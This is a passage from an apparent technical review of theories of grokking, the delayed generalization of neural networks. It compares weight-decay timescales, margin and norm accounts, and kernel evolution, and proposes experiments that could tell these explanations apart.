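| Pracher and colleagues | Kernel strength in a Fourier direction | $\frac{1}{4\eta\lambda}\log\frac{ay-\Lambda_0^2}{ay-\Lambda_g^2}$ (weak decay) |
| Truong and colleagues | Squared weight norm | $\frac{1}{2\kappa\eta\lambda}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_\star}$ |
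| Schiffman | Lead that the Fourier modes provide | $\Omega\log\frac{p}{p-p_{\text{crit}}}$, with $\Omega\propto\frac{1}{\eta\lambda}$ |

The shared factor arises because weight decay sets the only slow rate in the system once the network has quickly fit its data and the loss only maintains that fit. Any change that takes a fixed multiple of $1/\lambda$ in continuous time takes the same multiple of $1/(\eta\lambda)$ in steps. The law $\frac1\lambda\log\alpha$ for the end of the kernel phase has this form, as does the delay in ridge regression, where the features never change. Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the timing whether features evolve.

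The accounts differ in the number that multiplies $1/(\eta\lambda)$, but each of the three papers fits at least part of that number to data. A stronger test would measure the threshold in one experiment and use it, without refitting, to predict what happens when the initialization scale, the modulus or the share of training data changes. Truong and colleagues' second calibration, for the angle, comes closest, but it covers only a change from one modulus to a nearby one.

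A sharp jump in accuracy does not identify the mechanism either. Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, constructs a model with constant features and no weight decay that generalizes late and almost instantly. It learns one output at a fast rate $k_f$ and another at a slow rate $k_s$. The slow output contributes so little to the training loss that the loss falls below a chosen tolerance early. The score for an unseen number $z$, whose correct class is its sign, is

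$$z\,\big(1-2e^{-k_s t}\big) + \tfrac14 e^{-k_f t}.$$

The bracket changes sign at $t = \log 2/k_s$, when almost all the unseen examples become correct together. With $k_f = 1$ and $k_s = 0.1$, accuracy rises from 0 to 100% within 0.16 units of time, around $t = 6.9$. With $k_s = 0.01$, it does so within about $4\times10^{-14}$ units, around $t = 69$. The squared error on unseen examples falls smoothly throughout. Amir chose the score by hand to produce this behaviour, so the model shows that the behaviour is possible but is not evidence that neural networks work this way.

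### Observations that could separate the accounts

If margin growth causes the jump in test accuracy, the normalized margin should rise before or during the jump. To test this, researchers would need to record the smallest training margin and the weight norm together. But a rising normalized margin would not be enough to show feature learning. In the earlier ridge example, the weights go from about $(1, 10)$ to $(1, 0)$ while the training output stays at 1, so the normalized margin rises from 0.1 to 1 even though the features are constant. Researchers would also have to measure whether the kernel, with its overall scale removed, changes shape at the same time.

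Pracher and colleagues measured the kernel's shape in a network trained on addition mod 97. The kernel's periodic structure became clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, when training accuracy was already high. This counts against explanations that assume constant features for that network. The study did not track the margin, however, so it does not show whether the margin or the norm determined the timing.

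Runs without weight decay separate the accounts more clearly, provided the calculation avoids rounding errors. With cross-entropy loss, the margin account predicts eventual generalization after an exponentially longer wait, which is what Lyu and colleagues found on addition mod 97. With squared loss, the accounts based on norm minimization and on the error left by decay have nothing to drive further change once the loss reaches zero. Kumar's group and Gromov both saw networks generalize while their norm rose, which is evidence that generalization does not require a shrinking norm. These runs do not contradict Musat and colleagues' theorem, because the networks had not reached zero loss.

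The remaining test needs data on which preferring a large margin and preferring a small norm lead to different solutions. No such dataset exists for a homogeneous network under one norm, because the solution with the smallest norm at a fixed margin is also the one with the largest normalized margin. Misgrokking does distinguish the margin explanation from the simpler claim that small weights generalize.

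Minimizing the norm among exact fits can also give different predictions from minimizing it at a fixed margin. Take a linear model with two training inputs, $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$, both with label $+1$. The smallest weights with a margin of at least 1 are $(1, 0)$, while the only weights that output exactly 1 on both inputs are $(1, -2)$. On the new input $(1, 1)$, the first weights output $+1$ and the second output $-1$. Modular addition is a poor test of this difference because its symmetry allows a single network to be both solutions on the full addition table. A task in which some examples naturally have larger margins than others would show whether networks trained with squared loss and with cross-entropy end up with different predictions, as the two theories imply.

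Amir proves that even complete knowledge of the training trajectory does not determine when a model generalizes, because the same changes in the weights can affect two sets of unseen examples differently. Predicting the timing from the training margin therefore also requires an assumption about how the unseen data relate to the training data. He also proposes a procedure for measuring whether late progress comes from slow learning in fixed directions or from rotation of those directions, and for comparing the length of the accuracy jump with the delay before it, but he reports no measurements.
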